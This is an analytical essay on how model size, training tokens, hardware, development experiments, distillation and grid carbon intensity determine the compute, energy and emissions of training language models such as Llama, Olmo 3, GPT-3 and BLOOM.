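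The formula leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, a part of the work that was small in the models Kaplan and colleagues studied. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with a width of 4,096, it adds about 13% if the training windows are 8,192 tokens long. In Llama 2 13B, with windows half as long, it adds about 6%. (These figures use the formula in *CWM*, 6 × layers × width × window length. The common version with a 12 also counts comparisons with later tokens, which a language model does not need.)

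The formula also treats all parameters alike. Llama 3.1 8B has 524 million parameters in a table that turns each incoming token into a list of 4,096 numbers. The table has a row for each of 128,000 tokens, but the processor looks up only one row per incoming token. Such tables make up a larger share of small models, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) traces part of the disagreement between earlier scaling studies to how those studies counted the tables' parameters.

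Meta counts compute the same way. For its largest Llama 3.1 model, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the figure reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The match confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about energy use.

### Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that a developer with a fixed amount of compute should use most of it to make the model larger rather than to train on more text. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers did something similar. GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG have between 175 billion and 530 billion parameters, and were all trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Because the amount of text was almost constant, parameter count was a good guide to training compute, which may be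 one reason people still use it.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models. In one experiment, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving every model just enough text to use up the budget. The smallest models had too little capacity and the largest were trained on too little text, so the error was lowest in between. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of text each grew roughly with the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier result partly to Kaplan's team not matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, which made short runs look worse than necessary.

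"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its prediction that a smaller model trained on more tokens would outperform Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The two runs used about the same compute, but Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla also used almost twice the compute of GPT-3, which has 2.5 times as many parameters.

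The usual summary of the result is about 20 tokens per parameter, as in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). If every developer followed it, size would be a reliable way to rank training runs, but compute would grow with the square of size:

6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters would need a hundred times as much compute. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain than this proportional growth. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other teams have reproduced the proportional growth, but that one of them found a lower best ratio with higher-quality data. Meta's own experiments pointed to a higher ratio for its largest compute budget, about 41 tokens per parameter (402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens).

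### The same quality from a smaller model

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token:

loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

E is the error that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. A small model can therefore match a larger one by training on more text, but only if its size term is small enough for the extra text to offset.

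Each row of the table shows how much text a model would need to reach the loss that the formula predicts for Llama 2 13B, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The calculation uses the published values (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28).

| Parameters (billions) | Tokens needed (trillions) | Training compute (10²³ FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
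| 20 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 13 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 83 | 15 |

The model that reaches this loss with the least training compute has about 20 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model would need 25% more compute than the 13-billion-parameter model, and a 3-billion-parameter model almost ten times as much. A 1-billion-parameter model could not reach this loss with any amount of text. Below about 20 billion parameters, the smaller of two equally good models always takes more compute to train, so parameter count ranks them in the wrong order.

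The exact numbers are unreliable because they are based on the training data and model design that Hoffmann and colleagues used, and because the published coefficients are rounded in a way that biases predictions.

### Counting the cost of use

Developers accept the extra training cost because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this to the calculation. Running a model needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token. For a given quality, they looked for the combination of size and text that minimises

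6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens in use

In one of their examples, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to the same quality instead would save 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs, or 17%, across training and use. The smaller model saves about 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs in use, so training it must take about 0.7 × 10²² more.

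The gap is wider in a larger example. A developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. That model is less than half the size and takes 28% less compute for training and inference combined, but training it takes about 29% more compute.

Sardana and colleagues then trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters to check whether such long training still helps. Their smallest model kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others up to as many as 1,000, the most their budget allowed. The models improved more slowly than a formula fitted to shorter runs predicts, so the table above probably understates how much text and compute the 3-billion-parameter model would need.

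The calculation has other weaknesses. Developers must guess the demand for a model before they train it, and a FLOP can cost far more when a model is in use than during training, because GPUs are often mostly idle while they generate text. Correcting for the cost difference would favour small models even more.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is close to the size its experiments indicated was best for its training computation. But Meta says it trained the smaller models for much longer than those experiments indicated, because they then perform better for the same amount of computation in use.

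### Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B

The table shows the models for which Meta has published parameter counts, tokens and GPU-hours. The Llama 2 figures come from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The others come from *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024) and *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, which are model cards, the pages of basic facts that Meta publishes with its models. Compute is calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

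| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (10²² FLOPs) | GPU-hours (thousands) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 2 | 290 | 8.4 | 184 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 | 2 | 150 | 15.6 | 369 | 62 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 | 2 | 29 | 84 | 1,720 | 291 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 15 | 1,900 | 72 | 1,460 | 420 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 15 | 210 | 630 | 7,000 | 2,040 |
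| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 3,790 | 30,840 | 8,930 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 | up to 9 | 7,300 | 6.6 | 370 | 107 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 | up to 9 | 2,800 | 17 | 460 | 133 |

Within Llama 2, every model trained on the same amount of text, and emissions rise almost in proportion to size. The 70B model has 10 times as many parameters as the 7B and emitted 9.3 times as much. Across generations, size is a misleading guide to emissions. Llama 3.1 8B emitted 44% more than Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. It also came close to the older model in quality, scoring 66.7% on MMLU against 68.9%, as Meta would expect from training a small model for so long.

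Meta estimated all of the emissions by multiplying rated power by GPU-hours and a fixed factor. For Llama 2, that factor is 0.4235 kg per kWh, the product of a PUE of 1.1 and the US average carbon intensity of 0.385 used in *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on the first Llama models. The Llama 2 figures leave out server overhead.

By the formula, Llama 3.1 8B needed 4.6 times as much compute as Llama 2 13B (7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs against 1.56 × 10²³). But its emissions were 6.7 times as high. The difference comes from the hardware and how well Meta used it:

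6.7 ≈ 4.6 ÷ 1.17 × 1.75 × 0.97

Meta trained Llama 2 on A100 GPUs rated at 400 W, and Llama 3.1 on newer H100s rated at 700 W, or 1.75 times as much. An H100 can do about three times as much arithmetic per second as an A100, so emissions per FLOP should have fallen. But judging by Meta's GPU-hours, each H100 did only 1.17 times as much, about 137 trillion FLOPs per second compared with 118 trillion. The H100s ran at about 14% of their peak speed, and the A100s at 38% of theirs. The last factor, 0.97, comes from a slightly lower carbon factor in the later calculation.

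Meta does not explain the low speed. The GPU-hours may include restarts, fine-tuning or the later stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, and small models probably have trouble keeping so many GPUs busy. H100s working at 14% of their peak probably also drew less than 700 W, so the energy gap may be smaller than 6.7 times. Each H100 training Olmo 3 7B, which is almost the same size as Llama 3.1 8B, did about 295 trillion FLOPs a second. At that speed, Llama 3.1 8B would have needed about 680,000 GPU-hours and emitted about 195 tonnes by Meta's method, still three times the figure for Llama 2 13B.

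### Llama 3.2 1B and the models it learned from

Llama 3.2 1B has less than a tenth of the parameters of Llama 2 13B and, by the formula, needed less than half the compute, but its estimated emissions are 1.7 times as high. Meta made it by pruning a larger model (removing some of the trained parameters) and then using distillation to recover the lost quality, rather than by the usual training from scratch.

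In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next. Here, Meta also gave it the scores, called logits, that Llama 3.1 8B and 70B assigned to every possible next token. These scores contain more information, such as whether two tokens were almost equally likely.

Generating logits with the 70B teacher model takes about 140 billion FLOPs per token, while a full training step for the 1B model takes about 7.4 billion. Meta lists 86,000 GPU-hours for generating logits for the 1B and 3B models together. Even at an H100's peak speed of about 1,000 trillion FLOPs a second, that is enough to run both teachers over only about 2 trillion tokens, not the full 9 trillion. Meta may have used the teachers on only part of the text, or it may have counted some of their computation in the 1B model's 370,000 training GPU-hours, which would help explain why the formula gives so few FLOPs for those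 hours.

Meta's total of 240 tonnes is the sum of the two models' training emissions, 107 and 133 tonnes, and leaves out logit generation. The 86,000 hours of logit generation would add about 25 tonnes by the same method.

Training the teachers, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, is a much larger omission, at an estimated 2,460 tonnes for the two together. Attributing all of that to the 1B model would raise its footprint from 107 to about 2,600 tonnes. Splitting it equally among the 1B model, the 3B model and the teachers' own users would raise it to about 940 tonnes. The same question of attribution can arise for ordinary small models, because Meta also used the 405B model to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 models after pretraining.

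If each student model's footprint includes all the emissions from training its teacher, developers can't hide a large training run by publishing only the small model that came out of it. But this method counts the same emissions several times, so adding up the footprints of the Llama models this way would give far more than Meta emitted.

Leaving out a teacher model's emissions is reasonable when the teacher would have existed anyway. Llama 3.1 came out two months before Llama 3.2 and had its own users, so someone choosing between finished models can reasonably leave out its training and count only the pruning, distillation and logit generation. But a developer could not have made the 1B model with only 107 tonnes of emissions, because training its teachers first emitted another 2,460. If a developer trains a large model only to teach smaller ones, all of its emissions should be divided among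 the smaller models.

Meta also argues on its model cards that open release means others will not incur these training emissions. That holds only for developers who would otherwise have trained a similar model and now do not. Several developers have since trained their own models of about the same size, including OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 8B.

### Scout and Maverick

Llama 4 is an even clearer case where total parameter count does not determine training energy and emissions. Both released models, Scout and Maverick, use a mixture-of-experts design. Scout has 16 experts, or sub-networks, and Maverick has 128, but each model uses 17 billion parameters per token. The table lists Llama 4 figures from Meta's model card, *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, alongside the dense Llama 3.1 405B.

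| | Scout | Maverick | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 109 | 400 | 405 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 17 | 17 | 405 |
| Tokens (trillions) | about 40 | about 22 | 15.6 |
| GPU-hours (millions) | 5.0 | 2.38 | 30.84 |
| GPU-hours per trillion tokens | 125,000 | 108,000 | 1,977,000 |
| Emissions (tonnes) | 1,354 | 645 | 8,930 |

Training Maverick emitted less than half as much carbon as training Scout, although Maverick has 3.7 times as many parameters. Maverick also has almost as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B and scored about the same on MMLU (85.5% against 85.2%), but training it emitted about a fourteenth as much carbon.

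Scout and Maverick needed similar numbers of GPU-hours per trillion tokens, as their equal active parameter counts would predict. Scout needed 16% more, but this difference is too small to interpret because Meta gives only approximate token counts. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) makes the same kind of estimate, 8 to 9 million tokens per GPU-hour, and describes this as only a rough check, since both models also trained on images and GPU use varies between phases of training.

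Meta's emissions figures for both models, in tonnes, equal GPU-hours × 0.7 kW × 0.387 kg per kWh, so they differ by the same factor of 2.1 as the GPU-hours and add no independent evidence. Because the formula uses 0.7 kW for both models, the figures cannot reveal whether one design drew more power than the other. The GPU-hours are better evidence because they reflect how long the hardware was busy.

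### Active parameters times tokens

Using active instead of total parameters in the formula removes the most obvious error. With total parameters, the formula gives Maverick about twice the compute of Scout and 1.4 times that of Llama 3.1 405B, while with active parameters it gives Maverick about half the compute of Scout. The same change brought OLMoE, the Allen Institute's mixture-of-experts model, close to a dense model with about the same number of active parameters.

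The table applies the corrected formula to all seven Llama models that trained on H100s, in order of compute.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Compute (10²² FLOPs) | GPU-hours (millions) | GPU-hours per 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 | 6.6 | 0.37 | 56,000 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 | 17 | 0.46 | 27,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 72 | 1.46 | 20,000 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 | 224 | 2.38 | 11,000 |
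| Llama 4 Scout | 17 | 408 | 5.0 | 12,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 630 | 7.0 | 11,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 3,790 | 30.84 | 8,000 |

Multiplying active parameters by training tokens ranks all seven models correctly by GPU-hours. Ranking by total parameters puts both Llama 4 models above Llama 3.1 70B, which used more GPU-hours than either. Ranking by active parameters alone is more accurate, but it doesn't distinguish Scout from Maverick.

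The formula is less good at predicting how much two models differ. If it were exact, the last column would be constant, but it varies sevenfold. Most of that variation comes from the smallest models, whose GPU-hours may include computation by their teacher models. The values for Scout, Maverick and Llama 3.1 70B are within about 16% of each other, even though Llama 3.1 70B is dense and the other two are mixture-of-experts models. The formula can therefore give a rough estimate of GPU-hours for another large model on the same hardware, but its estimates for small models will probably be too low.

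The formula also includes training tokens, so it does not measure model size alone. Developers who publish parameter counts do not always publish how much text they used, and without that number, the active parameter counts of Scout and Maverick are not enough to tell which took more computation to train.

Developers of some recent open models do disclose both. *UberWeb* (2026) reports that Trinity Large, with 400 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens and used 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Qwen3 8B, with a fiftieth of the total parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens and used 1.7 × 10²⁴. LFM2.5 1.2B trained on 28 trillion tokens, about 24,000 per parameter, and used about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs. An 8-billion-parameter model that the company DatologyAI trained on 1 trillion tokens used a quarter as many FLOPs as LFM2.5.

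These comparisons use estimated compute, not measured energy. If small models generally need more GPU-hours per FLOP, as in the Llama table, the energy gap between the 1.2-billion and 8-billion-parameter models is probably wider than fourfold.

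## Olmo 3: experiments and reinforcement learning around the final run

Multiplying active parameters by tokens gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to pretrain one model. Developers in 2025 and 2026 also put their models through several shorter stages of training and ran many experiments to choose the settings for each. Pretraining the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 took about 1,730 MWh of the roughly 12,300 MWh used by the whole project, according to the 2026 paper by Morrison and colleagues.

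### The stages of training

After pretraining Olmo 3, the Allen Institute put it through mid-training, which continued next-token prediction on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and general knowledge. A further stage increased the amount of text the model can handle at once to about 65,000 tokens.

Post-training then turns this base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example questions with good answers. In preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of answers to the same question and learns to make the better one more likely. Ettinger and colleagues made these pairs for the reasoning models by giving each question to two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and treating the larger model's answer as better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward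 for correct ones.

The Allen Institute released each size in two main versions. Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model that writes out its working at length before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both share a base model and a round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples, which also improved Instruct's maths and code. The table gives the energy for the final runs, including server and data-centre overhead.

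| Stage | 7B (MWh) | 32B (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 304.0 | 1,422.7 |
| Mid-training | 5.0 | 40.5 |
| Long-context extension | 3.5 | 26.6 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 2.9 | 24.9 |
| **Shared by both versions** | **315.4** | **1,514.7** |
| Reasoning model: preference optimisation | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning model: reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 98.0 |
| Instruction model: further fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.9 |
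| Instruction model: preference optimisation | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Instruction model: reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 4.3 |

For the 32B model, mid-training and the shared fine-tuning each cover two runs, because the developers trained two versions and merged them.

### Why reinforcement learning uses so much energy

In each cycle of reinforcement learning, one group of GPUs, the generator, produces several answers to each question, and a checker scores them. For maths, the checker compares the result with a known answer. For code, it runs tests, and for open-ended chat, another language model grades the answer. A second group of GPUs, the trainer, then adjusts the parameters so that answers scoring above their group's average become more likely. The generator receives the new parameters for the next cycle.

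Pretraining uses a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model changes with every update, so developers must keep generating new answers to train on instead of reusing old ones (*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2026). Generating text is also slower than reading it, because a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished text together but has to write an answer one token at a time.

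Answers from the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could reach 32,768. For the 32B version, Ettinger and colleagues used 160 GPUs to write answers and 64 to train on them. In a typical run, each cycle took about 1,000 seconds, including 125 seconds of training. The training GPUs were idle about 75% of the time and drew 130–220 W each, compared with about 600 W for those writing answers. Writing answers accounted for 86 of the 98 MWh.

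The 86 MWh figure is less certain than those for pretraining because it depends on an estimate of average power. Every generator figure in the paper is the GPU-hours multiplied by a flat 600 W and the usual overheads. At 500 W, post-training the 32B reasoning model would have taken 84 MWh instead of 98.

Better software can greatly reduce the computation this stage needs without changing the model. The first 7B reasoning run took 14 days on nine servers to make one pass through its questions. After Ettinger and colleagues stopped GPUs from waiting for the longest answers and let them load new parameters without pausing, the same pass took 7 days on five servers, using 72% fewer GPU-hours.

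Slowing the GPUs' clocks can also save energy, since a faster chip doesn't help much while it waits for data. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, cut GPU energy per training token by up to 28% this way, with almost no loss of speed. A controller that chose the clock speeds during the run saved up to 17%. The 28% saving came from a setup with 8 GPUs generating text and 32 training, in which each group waited for the other. Most of Olmo 3's GPUs generated text almost continuously, so its savings would probably be smaller.

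### Reasoning and instruction models of the same size

After the shared stages, post-training used 98.5 MWh for the 32B reasoning model and 5.7 MWh for the 32B instruction model, a 17-fold difference between two models with the same number of parameters. The reasoning model's trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens of answers, 33 times as many as the instruction model's. The extra training improved performance on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, where the current 32B reasoning model scored 78.1% and the instruction model 57.9%.

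The difference is much smaller as a share of the total. The 98.5 MWh is about 6% of the 1,515 MWh that went into the shared base, so training the reasoning model from start to finish took only 6% more energy than training the instruction model. At 7B, post-training the reasoning model took 8.5 MWh, 1.8 times the 4.6 MWh for the instruction model, but the totals differ by about 1%.

Both ratios depend on how long developers choose to continue reinforcement learning. The 32B figure covers 95,900 GPU-hours, or about 18 days on 224 GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues describe a run of about 5 days for the first release and another 21 days for an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think. Those periods total about 26 days, not 18, but the 32B figure must include much of the extension. If reinforcement learning had stopped after 5 days on the same number of GPUs, post-training would have used about 28 MWh, five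 times the instruction model's figure.

The 7B ratio could be too low. Morrison and colleagues list 9,760 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for the reasoning model, but the 14-day run on nine servers would have taken about 24,000. Using the higher figure would raise the ratio from 1.8 to nearly 6.

Reinforcement learning took 4.3 MWh for each of the two instruction models, even though one has 4.6 times as many parameters as the other. Their trainers processed similar numbers of tokens, 679 million at 7B and 564 million at 32B. The smaller model's GPUs may have spent much of their time waiting, in which case the flat 600 W overstates their energy use.

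### Experiments and discarded runs

Final runs produced less than a sixth of the project's emissions.

| Source | Carbon (tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 | 15% |
| Development | 2,757 | 65% |
| Data generation | 675 | 16% |
| Making the hardware | 172 | 4% |
| Total | 4,251 | 100% |

Development covers experiments, tuning and failed runs. Data generation, in which existing models write training examples, took 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer in Tennessee. Its energy and carbon figures are rough because Morrison and colleagues assumed 200 W per GPU and applied the overheads and carbon intensity of their Texas data centre.

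The next table covers everything except data generation.

| Stage | All GPU-hours (thousands) | Final runs (thousands) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074 | 1,285 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481 | 62 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300 | 21 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 67 | 2 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413 | 115 | 91.8% |
| Total | 8,335 | 1,485 | 82.2% |

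The fine-tuning of the 32B model is an example of how these hours accumulate. The developers trained four versions at once for 36 hours, each on 256 GPUs with a different learning rate. They merged two into the final model, so half of that work counts as development. Earlier trials with other data and settings raised the development share further. Pretraining has the lowest development share because its final runs are so large.

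Reinforcement learning and its experiments together took a third more GPU-hours than pretraining the 32B model, though reinforcement learning was a small part of the final runs. The search for a good mid-training mixture took even more, accounting for 35% of all development compute, while the final mid-training runs needed only 62,000 GPU-hours.

### The rise in the development share

Morrison and colleagues describe the 82% as an increase from about 50% in their 2025 paper on the earlier OLMo models, but the two percentages have different bases. In 2025, they reported that development had about half the impact *of the final runs*, which is about a third of the total.

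| Measure | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Development as a share of all GPU-hours | 41% | 82% |
| Development as a share of all GPU energy | 33% | 81% |
| Development emissions relative to final runs | 0.5 | 4.3 |

On a consistent basis, the increase is larger than Morrison and colleagues claimed. They attribute it to the added stages, each of which needs its own experiments, but their figures give little support to this explanation. Without fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, development would still take 79% of the GPU-hours, and it takes 68.5% of those for pretraining alone. Mid-training was not a new stage, since the earlier project had included experiments on it. Most of the increase therefore came from running far more experiments on pretraining and data mixtures.

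Part of the increase depends on which runs count as final. The 2025 paper counts six unreleased models among its final runs, although the developers trained them for internal experiments. Training these models used 84 MWh, and counting that energy as development would raise development's share of the total from 33% to 40%.

The 2026 paper also says the project emitted roughly eight times as much carbon as the earlier one (4,251 tonnes against 493). However, the 2025 figure leaves out server overhead, and adding it would bring the earlier project to about 840 tonnes and the ratio to about five.

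### Development at other organisations

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern in company finances. They estimated that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of research spending on compute at OpenAI in 2024 (about $5 billion), 12.3% at Z.ai ($216 million) and 22.6% at MiniMax ($141 million). Z.ai and MiniMax, both much smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange.

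Morrison and colleagues cite this range, 10–23%, to support their own finding that final runs took 18% of GPU-hours. The agreement is encouraging, but Denain and Wu measured spending rather than GPU-hours, and a rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle. They note that research jobs usually keep GPUs less busy than final runs do, so development's share of energy could be lower than its share of spending. They also had to assume how efficiently the GPUs worked and what an hour cost. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and without the company's video models the share would be about 12%.

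Training logs from the French laboratory Kyutai give more direct evidence. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, used them to study Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter model that holds spoken conversations. Excluding work on the text model underlying Moshi, final training took less than 4% of the compute. Design and tuning took 71%, and debugging and failed runs almost 14%. Another 11% went to safety analyses and ablation studies, which remove or change one part of a model to see how much it matters.

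The ratio of a model's full cost to the cost of its final run depended heavily on how novel the model was. It was about 6.5 for the text model, which had a fairly standard design, and about 40 for the main speech model. A single multiplier, such as the factor of five in the Olmo 3 paper, would therefore be a poor guide to the development cost of another model.

### Sharing development among released models

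A model's parameter count does not show how many other models the developers trained and discarded, which is the H in the formula of Schwartz and colleagues. It also does not show how much text the model generated during reinforcement learning, so it cannot distinguish the 32B reasoning model from the instruction model.

Development emissions are difficult to assign to individual models because the same experiments served several of them. Ettinger and colleagues worked out their recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the 32B model. The table, which leaves out hardware, divides the emissions from development and data generation among the models in three ways and adds them to those of the final runs.

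| How development and data generation are divided | Two 7B models (tonnes) | Two 32B models (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 109 | 537 |
| Equally among the four models | 1,825 | 2,253 |
| In proportion to final-run emissions | 688 | 3,391 |
| Entirely to the 7B models | 3,541 | 537 |

Dividing development emissions in proportion to final-run emissions keeps the larger models' footprint at about five times that of the smaller ones, but only because this rule assumes that development emissions grow with those of the final run. Equal division almost removes the gap, but oddly, a developer could then lower each model's footprint by releasing more versions. The last row assigns development emissions to the model size on which the developers worked out the recipe, which reverses the ranking. This is an extreme case, because they also ran experiments on the 32B model.

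As with the teacher models of Llama 3.2 1B, whether to count development depends on the decision. Someone choosing between finished models can leave it out, but someone planning a new model should count the experiments it will need. Fewer experiments may be needed if other developers have already published what works. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not.

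Even the 4,251-tonne total excludes the emissions from training the Qwen3 models that Olmo 3's developers used to write preference data and grade answers.

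## GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM: similar size, different carbon

Most of Olmo 3's training ran in one Texas data centre, so its emissions closely followed its electricity use. This relationship doesn't hold across models trained on different grids. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Meta's OPT-175B (2022) each have 175 billion parameters, and BigScience's BLOOM (2022) has 176 billion. The usual estimates of the carbon from their training electricity are 552, 75 and 25 tonnes respectively.

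All three models are now historical. Llama 3.1 8B has about a twentieth of their parameters, yet its pretraining took more than twice the compute of GPT-3, estimated at six FLOPs per parameter per token. People still quote the older models' footprints, and because the three are so close in size, comparing them can show what besides size drives emissions.

### Energy, hardware and grid

The GPT-3 figure is an outside estimate by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, published in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). OpenAI had published the run's total compute, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs, and told the team that each V100 GPU performed 24.6 trillion FLOPs per second and drew 330 W. This gives 3.55 million GPU-hours and, with a PUE of 1.10, 1,287 MWh. The carbon intensity is the weakest input because the team assumed the US average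 of 0.429 kg per kWh, and the 552 tonnes would rise or fall in proportion to the real value.

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported 75 tonnes for OPT in their paper *OPT*. They used 992 A100 GPUs, which reached up to 147 trillion FLOPs per second each, six times the speed of GPT-3's V100s. The energy figure that others quote, 324 MWh, comes from Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*. It equals 75 tonnes divided by a grid intensity of 0.231 kg per kWh, so it is not an independent measurement.

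BLOOM trained for 118 days on 384 A100 GPUs in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Luccioni and colleagues estimated the run's energy use at 433 MWh by multiplying 1.08 million GPU-hours by the A100's rated power of 400 W. France generates most of its electricity from nuclear power, so each kWh emitted only 0.057 kg of CO2e, for a total of 24.7 tonnes.

Tables often list the energy figures for GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM side by side, but GPT-3's 1,287 MWh includes data-centre overhead and the other two figures do not. The next table removes the overhead from GPT-3's figure, adds DeepMind's Gopher from the same period, and recalculates every model's emissions using the US average grid.

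| Model | Parameters (billions) | Energy without PUE (MWh) | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | Carbon (tonnes) | Carbon at 0.429 kg per kWh (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 1,170 | 0.429 | 502 | 502 |
| Gopher | 280 | 1,066 | 0.330 | 352 | 457 |
| OPT-175B | 175 | 324 | 0.231 | 75 | 139 |
| BLOOM | 176 | 433 | 0.057 | 25 | 186 |

GPT-3 emitted about 20 times as much carbon as BLOOM because it used 2.7 times as much energy and its grid emitted 7.5 times as much carbon per kilowatt-hour. OPT emitted three times as much as BLOOM while using a quarter less energy, because its electricity was four times as carbon-intensive. If both had been trained on the same grid, BLOOM would have emitted more than OPT. Meta's researchers found the same in *LLaMA* when they estimated both models' emissions using the US average carbon intensity, and their figures imply that BLOOM used about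 a third more energy.

Most of the energy gap between GPT-3 and BLOOM comes from hardware. Training BLOOM on 366 billion tokens took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, 23% more than training GPT-3. But each of BLOOM's A100 GPUs averaged about 99 trillion FLOPs per second over the whole run, four times the speed of GPT-3's V100s, and the A100s' rated power was only about a fifth higher than the power the V100s drew.

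Larger models in this group did not always use more energy or emit more carbon. Gopher has 60% more parameters than GPT-3 but, on these estimates, used 9% less energy and emitted 30% less carbon.

### Idle power and hardware

The 25 tonnes for BLOOM cover only the electricity the GPUs used during training. Luccioni and colleagues also measured the power used by the rest of the system. The network, storage and cooling used 27 kW with the servers off. Servers that were on but unused added 64 kW, and training added about 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. They counted the first two amounts, 91 kW together, as idle consumption, which added 257 MWh and 14.6 tonnes.

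The hardware estimate was based on 2,500 kg of emissions to make each server and 150 kg for each GPU, spread over six years at 85% use, which made BLOOM's share 11.2 tonnes. The total was 50.5 tonnes, twice the usual figure. An earlier paper by the BigScience team, *BLOOM* (2022), had put the total at 81 tonnes, including 45 tonnes from idle consumption.

The 50.5 tonnes probably still counts some electricity twice, because the rated 400 W and the 64 kW both include the power a GPU draws when idle. Multiplying the measured 200 kW by the length of the run gives about 565 MWh and 32 tonnes, compared with 39 tonnes for the two electricity items together. The total including hardware is then 43 tonnes.

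The next table uses the published figures and adds what the same run would have emitted on the US average grid.

| Source | French grid (tonnes) | Share | US average grid (tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs at work | 24.7 | 49% | 186 | 61% |
| Idle power | 14.6 | 29% | 110 | 36% |
| Making the hardware | 11.2 | 22% | 11.2 | 4% |
| Total | 50.5 | 100% | 307 | 100% |

Manufacturing emissions occur where the chips are made, so a clean grid at the training site doesn't reduce them. They make up 22% of BLOOM's footprint in France but would make up only 4% in an average US data centre. Emissions from idle power fall on a cleaner grid, as those from the GPUs do, and they make up a smaller share of the footprint in France than they would in the US.

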